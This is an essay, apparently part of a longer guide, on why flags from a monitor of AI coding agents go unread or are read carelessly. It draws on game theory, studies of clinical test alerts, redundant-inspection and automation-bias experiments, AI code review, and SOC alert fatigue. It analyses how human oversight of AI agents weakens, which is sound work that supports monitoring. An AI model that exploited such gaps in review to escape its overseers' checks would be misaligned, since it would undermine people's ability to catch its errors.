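A job can go undone even if nobody is confused, embarrassed or careless. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game called the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone gains b if at least one person acts, but each person who acts loses c. Because c is smaller than b, it is worth acting if nobody else will.

Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to read a flagged transcript, and that if anyone reads it, each engineer on the team saves an average of 50 minutes of later trouble. Then c/b is 10/50, or 0.2. Engineers who read the transcript gain an average of 40 minutes, whatever their colleagues do. Those who don't read it gain the full 50 minutes if a colleague does, and nothing otherwise.

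If everybody else were sure to read the flag, each engineer would do better to leave it. If everybody else were sure to leave it, each would do better to read it. When all the engineers follow the same strategy, the only stable outcome is for each to leave the flag with some probability q that makes the two choices equally good:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

The left side is the gain from acting, and the right side is the gain from leaving it to the others, which is b multiplied by the chance that at least one of the other n − 1 people acts. Solving for q gives (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). All n people abstain with probability q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

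| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 8.9% |
| 6 | 28% | 14.5% |
| 12 | 14% | 17.3% |

These figures are for c/b = 0.2. The formula isn't needed for one person, because someone who knows that nobody else can act compares 50 minutes with 10 and reads the transcript. In this model, adding people makes each person less likely to act and also raises the chance that nobody acts, which approaches 20% as the group grows.

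With the example team's six engineers, 14.5% of flags would go unread. The team's monitor correctly flags an average of 2.7 serious problems a day, so the engineers would leave about two of them unopened over a five-day week. Yet each flag would get an average of 1.65 readers, because more than half would be read by two or more engineers. If one engineer read every flag instead, the team would spend about 40% fewer hours in total.

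Having one engineer read the flags is also stable in the model. If everyone knows that Maria reads them, nobody else gains by reading them, and Maria still does better by reading them than by ignoring them. But when six engineers are interchangeable, nothing determines which of them should do it.

The model makes strong assumptions. Checking a flag takes everyone the same effort and brings everyone the same benefit, and everyone knows how much of each. People care only about their own gains. They choose once, at the same moment, without talking or seeing what anyone else has done, and one person checking is enough. Real engineers can see that a flag has been open since the morning, or message a colleague about it. Some also know the code well and can read the transcript in two minutes. If people can wait and see, a more likely result is that everyone waits for a while before somebody checks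 the flag, so flags are more often handled late than missed altogether.

Laboratory tests support only half of the prediction. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the game in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But groups with no volunteer became rarer as group size increased, while the theory predicts they should become more common. The researchers could explain this by assuming that people's choices are partly random, since in a large group even a little unplanned volunteering makes it likely that somebody acts. The 14.5% is therefore a poor forecast for a real team. The model is more useful for showing that sensible people who all want a flag read can still leave it unread.

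### Test results sent to two doctors

Doctors who receive abnormal test results electronically are in a similar position to engineers who receive flags. The message arrives silently among many others, and nobody can see the danger until they open the message and think about it. Singh, Thomas and colleagues tracked 1,196 alerts about abnormal scans and X-rays at a US veterans' medical centre in Houston and its satellite clinics, in *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (2009). About half of the alerts went to one clinician and half to two.

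After two weeks, 24.0% of the alerts sent to two clinicians were still unread, compared with 12.0% of those sent to one. If anything, a second recipient should have made an alert less likely to go unread, because the researchers counted it as read if either person opened it. Two people who each independently ignored 12% of their alerts would both ignore the same one less than 2% of the time.

The effect on patients' follow-up is less clear. Four weeks after the alert, 8.7% of the results sent to two clinicians had received no follow-up, such as a further test or a call to the patient, compared with 6.6% of those sent to one. That gap could easily be chance (p = 0.17). After Singh and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the alerts, such as the type of scan and whether the radiologist had also phoned, the odds of no follow-up were about twice as high with two recipients (95% confidence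 interval 1.06 to 3.5). Without the adjustment, the odds are only about 1.35 times as high, so the result depends heavily on whether the statistical model handled those differences correctly.

The system always alerted whoever had ordered the scan, and also alerted the patient's regular primary care provider if the person ordering was a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in. Second recipients were therefore not assigned at random, and the alerts with two recipients were disproportionately for scans ordered by people who did not normally look after the patient. Trainees were in the clinic for only half a day to a day every two weeks, and 49% of the alerts for scans they had ordered went unread.

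A rough calculation suggests that trainees could explain nearly all of the gap between the 24% of alerts that went unread with two recipients and the 12% with one. If every trainee's alert went to a second clinician, as the system's rules imply, trainees' scans account for 94 of the 146 unread alerts in the two-recipient group. Of the remaining 415 alerts in that group, 52 went unread, or 12.5%, compared with 12.0% for single recipients. Singh and colleagues' model took account of trainees and still put the odds of an alert going unread about twice as high with two recipients, so either the rules had exceptions or other differences between the groups were hiding an effect. In any case, the raw comparison is not good evidence that the second recipient caused the first to ignore the alert.

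There is a little direct evidence of diffusion of responsibility. When the researchers phoned clinicians about results with no recorded follow-up, seven clinicians volunteered that somebody else was responsible. The study didn't set out to collect reasons, so others may have thought the same without saying so. The consequences could be serious, since 11 of the 92 results without timely follow-up led to a new diagnosis of cancer.

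This study was observational, and Singh and colleagues suggested only that the rate of follow-up may have been lower because each of the two notified clinicians believed the other would act. A later review, *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures*, describes the study as an intervention that tried out notifying two clinicians, and states this explanation with more certainty.

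Interviews with medical staff make the explanation more plausible but also suggest another, that colleagues may disagree about who is responsible. Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, ran focus groups with 44 staff at two veterans' medical centres. One primary care provider thought surgeons should deal with their own alerts and complained that "everybody expects us to be the backup". If a surgeon relies on a backup who doesn't accept the role, each can reasonably think the other is responsible for the result.

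However, the same provider complained mainly about the workload. Another described getting 60 to 70 alerts a day that took two or three minutes each, or at least two hours in total. Copying alerts to a second person adds to this load, so an alert with two recipients could go unread because both have too many. Similarly, a team that sends every flag to all six engineers blurs who is responsible for it and also gives each engineer six times as many flags as they would get if the team divided them up.

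People may also open an alert without acting on it. In the imaging study, 7.3% of the read alerts received no timely follow-up, compared with 9.7% of the unread ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Some clinicians had found the result in the patient's record without opening the alert, and others had opened the alert and done nothing. Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2010), in *Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results In An Electronic Medical Record*, found much the same with 1,163 alerts about blood tests. Of the read alerts, 6.4% lacked timely follow-up, compared with 10.1% of the unread ones. A team that only counts how many flags its engineers open could therefore misjudge how many problems they handle.

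The American Medical Association notes the same confusion when several clinicians receive a test result. It says Veterans Health Administration policy makes the clinician who ordered the test responsible for following up, unless another qualified clinician has authority to receive results in their absence. The nearest equivalent for agents would be to make the developer who started the run responsible for following up on its flags.

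### Which predictions apply to transcript queues

None of this evidence comes from people reading agents' transcripts. The prediction that sharing a review among a team slows it down has the most direct support. In a randomised trial at Meta, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023, *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*) found that picking one reviewer for code changes assigned only to a team cut the time in review by 11.6%. Reading code changes is different from reading transcripts, but the people and the tools are similar. Only the clinic data support the prediction that shared flags will more often go unread, and the trainees' absences and the volume of alerts could account for much of the difference in those data.

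The prediction that each engineer will be less likely to open a shared flag than one sent only to them is based on an analogy with staged emergencies. The analogy is fairly strong, because the effect has appeared in many different situations and because the students in the seizure experiment were as cut off from each other as colleagues who share a queue without talking. The analogy is weaker for the idea that engineers will respond better to an obviously serious flag, because the evidence for that idea involves physical danger that people could see for themselves.

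The claim that a bigger team will leave more flags that nobody opens has the least support. It follows from the volunteer's dilemma, but the laboratory groups and the street footage both showed the opposite. A manager who wants to know whether six engineers miss more flags than three would have to measure it.

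## When a second reader makes the first less careful

A team worried about unopened flags could require two engineers to read each one. This should also catch some problems that a single reader would miss, which is why nuclear plants, chemical plants and airlines have more than one person make the same check. But if social loafing makes each engineer less careful, the two together can find fewer problems than one would alone.

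### How much two readers can afford to relax

Suppose a careful engineer has a 60% chance of spotting the problem in a bad transcript. If an equally careful colleague reads it independently, both miss the problem 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so at least one of them spots it 84% of the time.

Now suppose each reader relaxes because of the other, and finds a problem with a lower probability, q. Together they find it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^2. The pair is no better than one careful reader, who finds it with probability p, when

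1 − (1 − q)^2 = p, or q = 1 − √(1 − p)

For p = 0.6, this break-even value is about 0.37. If each reader's chance of catching a problem drops below that, the team does two readings and finds fewer problems than one careful person would.

| One careful reader finds | Two careful, independent readers find | Break-even value for each relaxed reader | Fall that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 16% | 46% |
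| 60% | 84% | 37% | 39% |
| 90% | 99% | 68% | 24% |

The better a lone reader is, the less two readers can relax before they lose their advantage over one. But if one engineer still reads as carefully as before, anything a less careful colleague finds is additional, so the pair can do worse than one careful reader only if both become less careful.

Loafing may also grow with the size of the group. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes a model by Scott Sagan in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, readers who would each find 60% of the errors alone would find 70% as a pair, 66% as a group of three and 48% as a group of four. The 15% is an assumption, so these numbers only illustrate how extra readers could do harm.

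The 84% also depends on the two readers missing different things. Suppose each reader finds 90% of the easy half of the problems and 30% of the hard half. Each still finds 60% on average, but together they find 99% of the easy problems and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. In general, the share the pair finds falls by the variance of the detection probability across problems, which is 0.09 here. If both readers then become a third less likely to find any given problem, the pair finds 60%, the same as one reader did before. If both read only the agent's final report, neither will find a problem that the report leaves out, however careful they are.

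### Pairs who watched the same automation

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether crews catch automation's errors better than individuals. In their study, 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid flagged events that needed a response, such as a gauge in its danger zone, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The gauges and map were always right, so anyone who consulted them could have caught every error. In each pair, the pilot made all the responses, while the co-pilot helped monitor the instruments and worked through multiplication problems.

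On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number. If two people each missed 31% of the events independently, both would miss the same one less than 10% of the time, so pairs should have done clearly better. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't help, nor did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Participants who had learned about these typical errors beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not miss significantly fewer events.

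Nobody recorded what the students looked at, so the pairs may have made less effort or may have overlooked the same things. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured checking directly in 36 people who ran a simulated chemical plant. One of the participants' three simultaneous tasks was to compare an automated system's diagnoses with the raw data. Each person could check up to 144 diagnoses in 48 minutes. People working alone fully checked 112 on average, while people who believed a partner shared the task checked 85. The two members of a pair together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone.

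Participants working alone checked 78% of the diagnoses, which gives a break-even value of 53%. Each member of a pair checked 59%, which is close to break-even. People in pairs checked slightly less as the session went on, while those working alone checked slightly more.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments, which counted the automation failures people found. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. If partners miss failures independently, a 25% fall should cancel the gain from adding a second person only when a lone person finds about 89% of failures. If the lone participants found fewer than that, the partners probably missed many of the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect a modest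 gain.

Cymek told other pairs to expect feedback on their individual performance. People in these pairs monitored about as well as people working alone, and having two people became an advantage. This is the most useful result for a manager, because it suggests that loafing depends on whether anybody will know what each person did.

### Checking after a machine or a colleague

Code review usually happens in sequence, so the later reader can often see what the earlier one found. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others checked boards where a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each person searched and for how long.

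The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images but missed five in the last 80. Participants who checked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about as much of it, and said they had worked hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people who followed the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a team could not detect this kind of loafing from a log of how long each engineer kept a transcript open.

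The robot still helped a lot. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a participant who kept its marks and found 3.3 more would have ended up with 98%, compared with about 80% for people working alone. But participants became less careful about the five defects the robot missed, which were the only ones left for them to find.

Having a partner does not always make people less careful. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for rare letter Es among similar-looking Fs. When nobody could see a partner's marks, team members searched as thoroughly as people working alone. Lone inspectors found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent inspectors.

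In another version, the later inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a highly reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the earlier inspectors, who knew that a partner would see their marks, and 7.6 for people working alone. Neither group differed significantly from the people working alone, but the pattern suggests that showing one inspector's marks to the next makes the earlier inspector slightly more careful and the later one slightly less. When the marks stopped appearing in the last quarter of the images, the pairs still found 67% of the targets.

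A weak partner can even make people work harder, which psychologists call social compensation. Cymek's 2024 paper also describes an older experiment in which people checked a document after a colleague had checked it. They spent less time and missed more errors if the colleague was highly reliable, but not if the colleague was less reliable. This is awkward for teams with a good monitor or first reviewer, because that reliability encourages everyone else to relax.

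Workload may matter too. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people who saw a reliable partner's results cut their own checking substantially, but they were also doing other tasks at the time, whereas the mammogram inspectors had only one task. Engineers who fit reviews around their own projects are more like the busy group.

### Double-checks at work

Nurses in children's hospitals often have to ask a colleague to check a medicine before they give it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses. They distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which one nurse tells the other something that could influence them, such as what dose to expect.

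The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these, an independent check for 1.0%, and an incomplete check or none for 6.5%. The odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double-check as without a complete one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the checks might have prevented a fair number of errors or none. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

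The double-check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses. Nurses may take more care over a check they choose to do, but the nurses or medicines involved may also have differed in other ways.

This is good evidence that a rule can produce thousands of double-checks with hardly any independent reading. It provides little evidence on whether independent reading works better, because the observers saw only 36 independent checks of the required kind. Other evidence is limited. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies of varying quality, and only three were randomised.

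An ethnographic study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, helps explain why nurses settle for primed checks. The rules required two signatures, but the nurses were short of time and often knew both the patient and the medicine. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Code reviewers could come to treat a rule that every pull request needs two approvals the same way, since the software records the approvals but not whether anybody thought about the code.

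In the 1990s, Porter, Siy and colleagues randomly assigned one, two or four inspectors to code that professional developers were writing for a commercial product. They also varied whether one team or two inspected it. These changes had no significant effect on how well the inspections found defects, but some combinations made the inspections take much longer. Loafing is one possible reason the extra inspectors didn't help. Another is that they found the same defects as everyone else.

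### When an AI reviews the code first

The other reader of an agent's code is now often an AI, and in Duma and colleagues' data it was often the only reviewer. The main argument for an automated first pass is the volume of pull requests. One developer quoted by Agarwal and colleagues thought that teams with too many pull requests must either add an automated first pass or "accept that human review becomes performative".

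*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI's code review affects a person's. In the study, 29 developers completed 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted defects. The developers reviewed some programs from scratch, some with a review by GPT-4 (an AI model now long out of date), and some with a review that listed every planted defect. The researchers presented this last kind of review as automatically generated.

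GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted defects on average. Developers kept 89% of the issues it raised, but their final reviews identified a median of 50% of the planted defects, the same as when they worked from scratch. If they had searched as well as they did alone and missed defects independently of GPT-4, the combined reviews would have found roughly 71%. So either the developers had largely stopped looking for themselves, or they and GPT-4 tended to find the same defects.

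Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review seem to have looked less widely. They commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those working from scratch, and they agreed more with each other about where the problems were. The additional issues GPT-4 raised were mostly minor, and it missed some serious ones, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16. Reviews with its help took an average of 56 minutes instead of 42, although that difference was not statistically significant, and the developers were no more confident in the result.

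With the complete list, developers usually reported every planted defect. Reading less carefully does no harm when the first reader misses nothing, and today's AI reviewers miss much less than GPT-4 did. But a better reviewer also gives people less reason to look for the defects it misses. The experiment was small, with 24 reviews in each condition, and its programs had at most 528 lines. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI review agents, still cites it as a warning against trusting the agents' reviews too much.

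A more recent study points to a similar risk when automated tests act as the first reader. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier, a coding agent's code was either correct, visibly broken or wrong in a way that still passed the checks. The 36 participants readily identified the visible faults but often missed the silent ones. The clean results may have reassured them, but the silent defects were also harder to find, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

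Reviewers who share an opinion of AI can also miss the same problems. In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers who trusted AI expected fewer logical errors in code labelled as AI-written and more problems with its quality. Those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. Two reviewers who trust AI might therefore both pay too little attention to a logical error in the same pull request.

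In ordinary projects, developers often ignore AI reviewers rather than rely on them. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reports that 60% of valid human comments led to code changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. In a company study, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), people wrote about as many comments per pull request after the company introduced an AI reviewer as before. This is some evidence against loafing, but the number of comments doesn't show whether people still looked for problems the AI had missed.

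### When a second reader is worth having

The most direct remedy is for readers to work separately and record their findings before seeing anyone else's. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. Tufano and colleagues similarly suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. Separate reading loses the time that AI review was meant to save, so a team that adopted AI review because it had too much to read could probably read separately only for its riskiest changes.

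Readers are also less likely to miss the same problems if they have different information. One engineer could read the code while another reads the transcript, or an AI could look at material that people tend to skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, including some by AI models that had opened the papers' published code. One scientist, commenting on a serious error, said a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". But somebody still has to check what the AI says it found. One of the scientists checked by asking Claude Code, and another admitted not reading all of the code.

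The team should also record each person's verdict and later tell them how they did. Cymek's 2018 experiments support this better than any other evidence here, because the loafing disappeared when people expected individual feedback. Two names under an approval wouldn't be enough, since they don't show who noticed what.

Having two people read the same transcript may be a poor use of time while other flagged transcripts remain unread, even if both read carefully and independently. Suppose two flagged transcripts each contain a problem, and two engineers have time to read one each. They find an average of 0.84 problems if both read the same transcript and 1.2 if they read different ones. Second readings therefore make most sense once every flagged transcript has been read, or when missing one particular problem would be much worse than missing another.

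## False alarms and unread alerts in security operations centers

Companies had software that raised more alerts than people could read long before they had coding agents. Many of these alerts go to a security operations center (SOC), a unit that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Some organisations staff their own SOC and others pay an outside provider. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) gives the typical staff as 2 to 10 people, so a SOC is often about the size of the example team.

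Antivirus software, network monitors and other tools send their alerts and logs to a central system. It converts them to a common format, looks for combinations that match rules the analysts have written, and ranks the results. A first-line analyst then checks each alert against what they know of the organization, often with a playbook (a written procedure for that kind of alert), and either closes it or escalates it to a specialist. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review. First-line analysts are often junior, so the least experienced people in a SOC may be making these unreviewed decisions.

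A SOC is the closest existing organization to a team that reads flagged transcripts. In both, software flags a small part of a very large record, and a person has to pick out the few items that aren't harmless. But reading alerts is an analyst's main job, while engineers fit transcript review around their own projects. Engineers also have better evidence. A transcript sets out what the agent did, and the developer who started the run can explain its purpose, whereas an analyst must piece together an intruder's actions from scattered logs. Engineers can usually stop an agent themselves, but some analysts at outside providers can only notify the customer and hope it acts.

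### Why most flags are false

Most of a monitor's flags can be false alarms even when it classifies most transcripts correctly. Each day, the example team's monitor flags an average of 2.7 of the 3 problem transcripts (90%) and 29.7 of the other 297 (10%). Only 2.7 of the 32.4 daily flags are real, a precision of 8.3%. Reading all the flagged transcripts takes 5.4 hours, with about five of them spent on transcripts with nothing seriously wrong.

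Suppose that a share p of all transcripts have a problem, and that the monitor flags a share d of those and a share f of the rest. Then

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

For the example team, this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%. When p is small, harmless transcripts far outnumber the others, so even a low f produces more false flags than real ones.

People tend to overlook how rare an event is when they judge whether an alarm is real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical example. In it, one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy ones. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

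The table shows what happens to the example team if serious problems become ten times rarer, or if the monitor flags a tenth as many harmless transcripts. The monitor flags 90% of the problems in every row.

| Problem transcripts per day | Share of harmless transcripts flagged | Real flags per day | False flags per day | Precision | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 2.7 | 29.7 | 8.3% | 5.4 hours |
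| 0.3 | 10% | 0.27 | 30.0 | 0.9% | 5.0 hours |
| 3 | 1% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 48% | 57 minutes |
| 0.3 | 1% | 0.27 | 3.0 | 8.3% | 33 minutes |

If the agents improve and problems become ten times rarer, the engineers still have five hours of reading a day, but they now read for nearly 19 hours to find each real flag instead of two. If the six engineers split the flags evenly, each would open a real one about once a month instead of roughly every other working day. Better agents therefore make each flag less worth reading, even though the monitor hasn't got worse.

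Improving detection hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught every problem would have a precision of only 9.2% if it flagged 10% of harmless transcripts. Axelsson concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. A team can usually reduce false alarms by raising its monitor's flagging threshold, but the monitor will then miss more problems.

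"False alarm rate" has two meanings in this field. Axelsson used it for the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, which is 10% for the example team. Other researchers use it for the share of alarms that are false, which is 92% for the same team. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a 10% false alarm rate to a customer whose analysts will find that more than nine in ten alerts are false.

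### Do false alarms make people worse at judging alerts?

Layman and Roden (2023) tested the effect of false alarm rates in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. Their subjects were 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, recruited mainly through computing courses and mailing lists. The volunteers played junior analysts deciding which alerts to escalate. Each alert concerned an account that had logged in from two distant cities in a short time, such as Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. This could mean that the password had been stolen or that the user had a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. A playbook gave typical travel times and a level of concern for each city.

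Each participant judged 50 alerts, plus two to test their attention. In one group, 25 of the 50 alerts were real, and in the other only 7 were, so 86% were false. Layman and Roden did not tell participants how reliable the alerts were or whether they had judged them correctly. They dropped one person who failed an attention test.

| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
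| Share of real alerts escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alerts that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Share of all decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time per alert (mean) | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

Participants who saw mostly false alarms caught an average of 69% of the real attacks, compared with 78% in the other group, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.098). With only seven real alerts per person, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

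Most of the drop in precision from 80% to 33% is again due to the base-rate problem. The medians for the 50% group imply that a typical participant escalated about 83% of real alerts and 21% of false ones. Someone who judged alerts the same way, but saw 7 real ones and 43 false ones, would have a precision of about 39%. So the participants in the 86% group were probably not much worse at telling real alerts from false ones, which fits the almost identical shares of correct decisions. They may also have been somewhat more cautious. One of them admitted escalating more alerts than seemed necessary "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

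The slower pace is harder to attribute to the mix of alerts alone. False alerts would have to take about three times as long to judge as real ones to account for the whole gap, and Layman and Roden did not compare how long the two kinds took.

The experiment doesn't test alert fatigue very well. The main task took about 15 minutes, but fatigue may take weeks to develop. Participants also had no other work and had to answer every alert, whereas tired analysts may leave alerts unopened. Studies that time how staff respond to hospital alarms on real shifts come closer to testing this. Layman and Roden note that an earlier experiment with phishing emails found that detection fell, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. The example team would be in that range if its problems became ten times rarer.

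### Alerts that are accurate but harmless

The title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) comes from an estimate by one analyst, who complained that "we still have to look at them". In the paper's survey of 20 practitioners, one said that 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. Most agreed that their tools often produced false positives. This was surprising because *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) had found in earlier interviews that analysts did not consider false positives a serious problem.

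Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners at seven SOCs and found that they meant different things by "false positive". Some alerts had no security event behind them. One provider had a customer that sold furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. Far more often, the detection rule had correctly found the activity it was written to detect, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for that activity, which one analyst called a "benign trigger". For example, the same provider's tools kept correctly reporting outdated versions of Java that many of its customers still ran. At another SOC, analysts investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and discovered that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

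A better rule would stop the furniture alerts, but better detection would not stop the Java alerts, because the software is already correct and only lacks knowledge about the customer. Monitors for agents will presumably have the same trouble. A flag that an agent has deleted forty files may be accurate, but anyone who knows that the agent created those files an hour earlier will see that nothing is wrong. The team could set the monitor to ignore deletions in the agent's temporary folder. This would remove many useless flags without making the monitor less sensitive elsewhere, but it would also hide the deletion of anything valuable that somebody had stored there.

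The interviews also suggest why analysts stop taking some alerts seriously. Several commercial tools gave only a generic one-line description and kept the reason for the alert secret, and one analyst said it was hard to have "high respect" for these. Analysts had more confidence in rules they had written themselves. Analysts at outside providers sometimes passed on nearly anything suspicious because they were afraid of looking incompetent or being fined. This sends the false alarms to the customer's staff, who then learn to ignore them.

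Managers helped recruit the interviewees, two thirds of whom worked at SOCs in Britain, so other SOCs may differ. The distinction between a false alarm and a benign trigger still seems sound.

Analysts can judge an alert correctly without understanding what caused it. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases from their own systems, including a scheduled security scan that looked like an attack and a laptop with an unstable wireless connection. The analysts had to say whether each alert was real and explain its cause. They gave the right verdict 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations were right. Guessing would give the right verdict about half the time, so explaining the cause is the harder test. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted which analysts would explain the alerts well.

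This was a small study of one SOC, but it suggests that judging reviewers by their verdicts can miss faulty reasoning. An engineer who closes a harmless flag for the wrong reason may later close a serious one for the same reason.

### When AI reads the alerts first

Researchers have worked for years on automating alert screening. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of software that filters alerts, ranks them, links related ones or uses language models to add context. A common motive for this work is alert overload. *REFINE* (2026), which describes a newer triage system, cites a 2025 research survey by Tariq and three colleagues, *Alert fatigue in security operations centres*, for the claim that overload directly lowers triage quality.

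Analysts have so far used language models mainly to understand alerts and less to decide what to do, according to another 2025 study that *REFINE* cites. Some systems do make the decision, such as one that *CORTEX* (2025) describes. It learns from analysts' past actions, closes the alerts it predicts they would close, and reportedly saves a lot of work while missing few threats. A system like this may also learn the analysts' mistakes. If its developers then test it against the same analysts' decisions, those mistakes will count as correct answers.

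Tsegai and colleagues had a better standard to test against because they knew which alerts came from an attack. They replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network and gave AI agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from the attack. The agents could search the surrounding records before closing or escalating each alert. Across five common agent setups, the agents missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

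The logs show that the agents tended to close an alert when their searches came back empty, although an empty result may only mean that they had searched in the wrong place. Four of the five set-ups closed at least 88% of attack alerts in that situation. Asking an agent to reconsider its decision made the results worse. In one set-up, the agent corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

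Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge decides. The judge applies a stricter standard for closing an alert than for escalating it. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, so people would have about 230 to read instead of 1,247.

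That is a big improvement, but the test may have been easier than it looks. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The agents could not have known this in advance, so their results are still informative, but the 3.1% is weak evidence about attacks that resemble ordinary work. Only two of the alerts concerned the stage where the attacker gained extra privileges on a machine.

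The study also counted missed alerts rather than missed attacks. If an attack sets off 225 alerts, a specialist who sees half of them will probably notice the attack. The example team can tolerate fewer misses, because a bad transcript gets at most one flag. If an AI first reader closed 40% of the real flags, the share of serious problems that reached an engineer would fall from 90% to 54%. With a 3.1% miss rate, the share would fall only to 87%.

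### How many alerts go unread?

Most published figures on uninvestigated alerts come from companies that sell a remedy, which is one of several reasons to distrust them. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports a survey of 250 IT and security professionals, who said their teams left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated. Prophet Security, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, commissioned the survey. Another vendor page, Vectra AI's *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity*, puts the share at 63%, and the two figures can't both describe the typical SOC. Such figures can also mislead because a SOC where an AI reads alerts first could claim to investigate every alert while its staff read fewer than before.

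The Prophet survey's numbers are hard to reconcile. Respondents said an investigation took 75 minutes on average, and over a quarter of their organisations received more than 500 alerts a day. To spend 75 minutes on 72% of 500 alerts, a SOC would need 56 analysts working eight-hour days. A few SOCs are that large, but in the rest, either most alerts got much less than 75 minutes, software did most of the work, or respondents were guessing.

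Respondents may also have counted different things. An alert can be a raw message from one tool or a ranked warning that the central system has assembled from twenty such messages. An analyst who closes an alert after reading its title might report it as investigated or as ignored. Similar inconsistencies probably affect estimates of false positives. Cybersecurity Dive reported on a survey by the research firm IDC and the security vendor FireEye that put false positives at 45% of alerts in SOCs and 53% at outside providers, far below 99%.

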